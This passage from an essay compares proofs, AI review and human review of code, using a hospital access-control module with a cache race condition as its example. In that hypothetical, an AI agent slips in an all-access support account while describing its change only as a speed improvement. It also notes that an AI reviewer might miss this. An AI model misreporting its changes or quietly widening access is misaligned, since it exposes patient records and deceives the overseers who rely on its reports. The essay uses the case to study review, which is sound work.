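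Theorem draws a different conclusion from the same problem. Even with more efficient tools, the effort of human review grows in proportion to the amount of code. If software generates the specifications, as in Theorem's translation project, ten times as much code would need no extra human work.

Specifications generated this way also preserve the old program's mistakes. If the old access-control code let the wrong people in, a faithful translation would too. Theorem also argues that many new features in a large program are transformations of existing ones, so the approach would apply to much ordinary development. That claim has much less support. Theorem's evidence comes from translating a textbook, and people usually ask for a new feature because they want the program to do something different.

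Proofs can save human effort in another way, because rules often change less than code. Suppose developers change a module 50 times a year but change the rule it must obey only twice. If a model repairs the proof after each code change, people need to read only the two short changes to the rule rather than judge all 50 changes to the code.

The machine's time is a bigger obstacle to using proofs than the reader's time. Agents often need days to produce a proof, while a review takes minutes, so a company that required proofs for all its code would probably release software more slowly than its rivals. This delay is a good reason to skip proofs for the layout of a settings page, but a weaker reason to skip them for a few thousand lines of code that control access to everything else.

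### One change to an access-control module

Suppose a hospital has a module that decides who may open each patient's record. Several threads handle requests at once, and each looks up the answer in a table of permissions. An AI agent submits a change that speeds up the module by caching recent answers. The change also adds a support account that can open every record. The agent describes the whole change as a speed improvement.

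The cache has a concurrency defect. Ana, a nurse, is moving to another ward, so an administrator removes her permission just as she opens a record:

| Step | Request thread | Administrator's thread | Table | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads that Ana is allowed | | allowed | empty |
| 2 | | removes Ana's permission | not allowed | empty |
| 3 | | clears any stored answer for Ana | not allowed | empty |
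| 4 | stores "allowed" | | not allowed | allowed |

Ana can now keep opening the record until something clears the cache. Of the six ways to interleave these four steps, only this one leaves the wrong answer in the cache. Nothing crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer would report nothing. If every step acquires and releases the same lock, there is no data race either, so a lockset check would also report nothing.

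Whether a proof attempt exposes the flaw depends on the rule being proved. If the specification only forbids access without valid credentials, the proof succeeds, because Ana's password still works. A better rule is that whenever the module grants a request, the table must have allowed it at some moment during that request. To prove this, the agent needs the invariant that the cache never contains "allowed" when the table does not. Step 4 violates this invariant, so the proof fails, and the four steps are a counterexample that anyone can replay.

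The agent could repair the code by making it hold one lock from when it reads the table until the answer is in the cache, and hold the same lock while it removes a permission and clears the cache. Requests that use the cache would also have to take the lock. The invariant then holds whenever the lock is free, and the proof covers any number of users and threads, as long as the model of the locks and the processor is right.

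The proof would not reveal a problem with the support account, because the account is in the table and the rule lets accounts in the table open records. A module that refused every request would also obey the rule, so excluding it would take a second rule requiring the module to let permitted staff in. The proof also would not show that the rest of the hospital's software calls the module before opening a record.

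**AI review.** A good reviewer might notice that the module reads the table and fills the cache in separate steps. It could confirm the problem with a test that pauses the request thread between the two steps, removes Ana's permission, and shows that she can still open the record. The reviewer might also ask why a speed improvement needs an account with access to everything, even though no rule mentions such accounts.

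It might equally miss both. A reviewer told to avoid false alarms could treat the account as something the hospital wanted, since adding an account is not a programming error. If it reported nothing, the hospital would learn only that one model, with one set of instructions, had found no problem worth mentioning.

A person who read the change would probably notice the support account, and could ask the support team whether they had requested it. No proof or model can supply that answer unless somebody has recorded it. A person also has to decide how quickly a removed permission must take effect. If the cache emptied every minute, the delay might be acceptable for a photo-sharing site but not for a hospital.

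The same person could easily overlook the bad ordering, particularly if the code for requests and the code for removing permissions were in different files. Reading the code and finding no fault would be little evidence that the threads were correct. Reading the rule is a much better use of that person's time, because it is one sentence long and someone who knows the hospital can see that valid credentials are not the same as permission.
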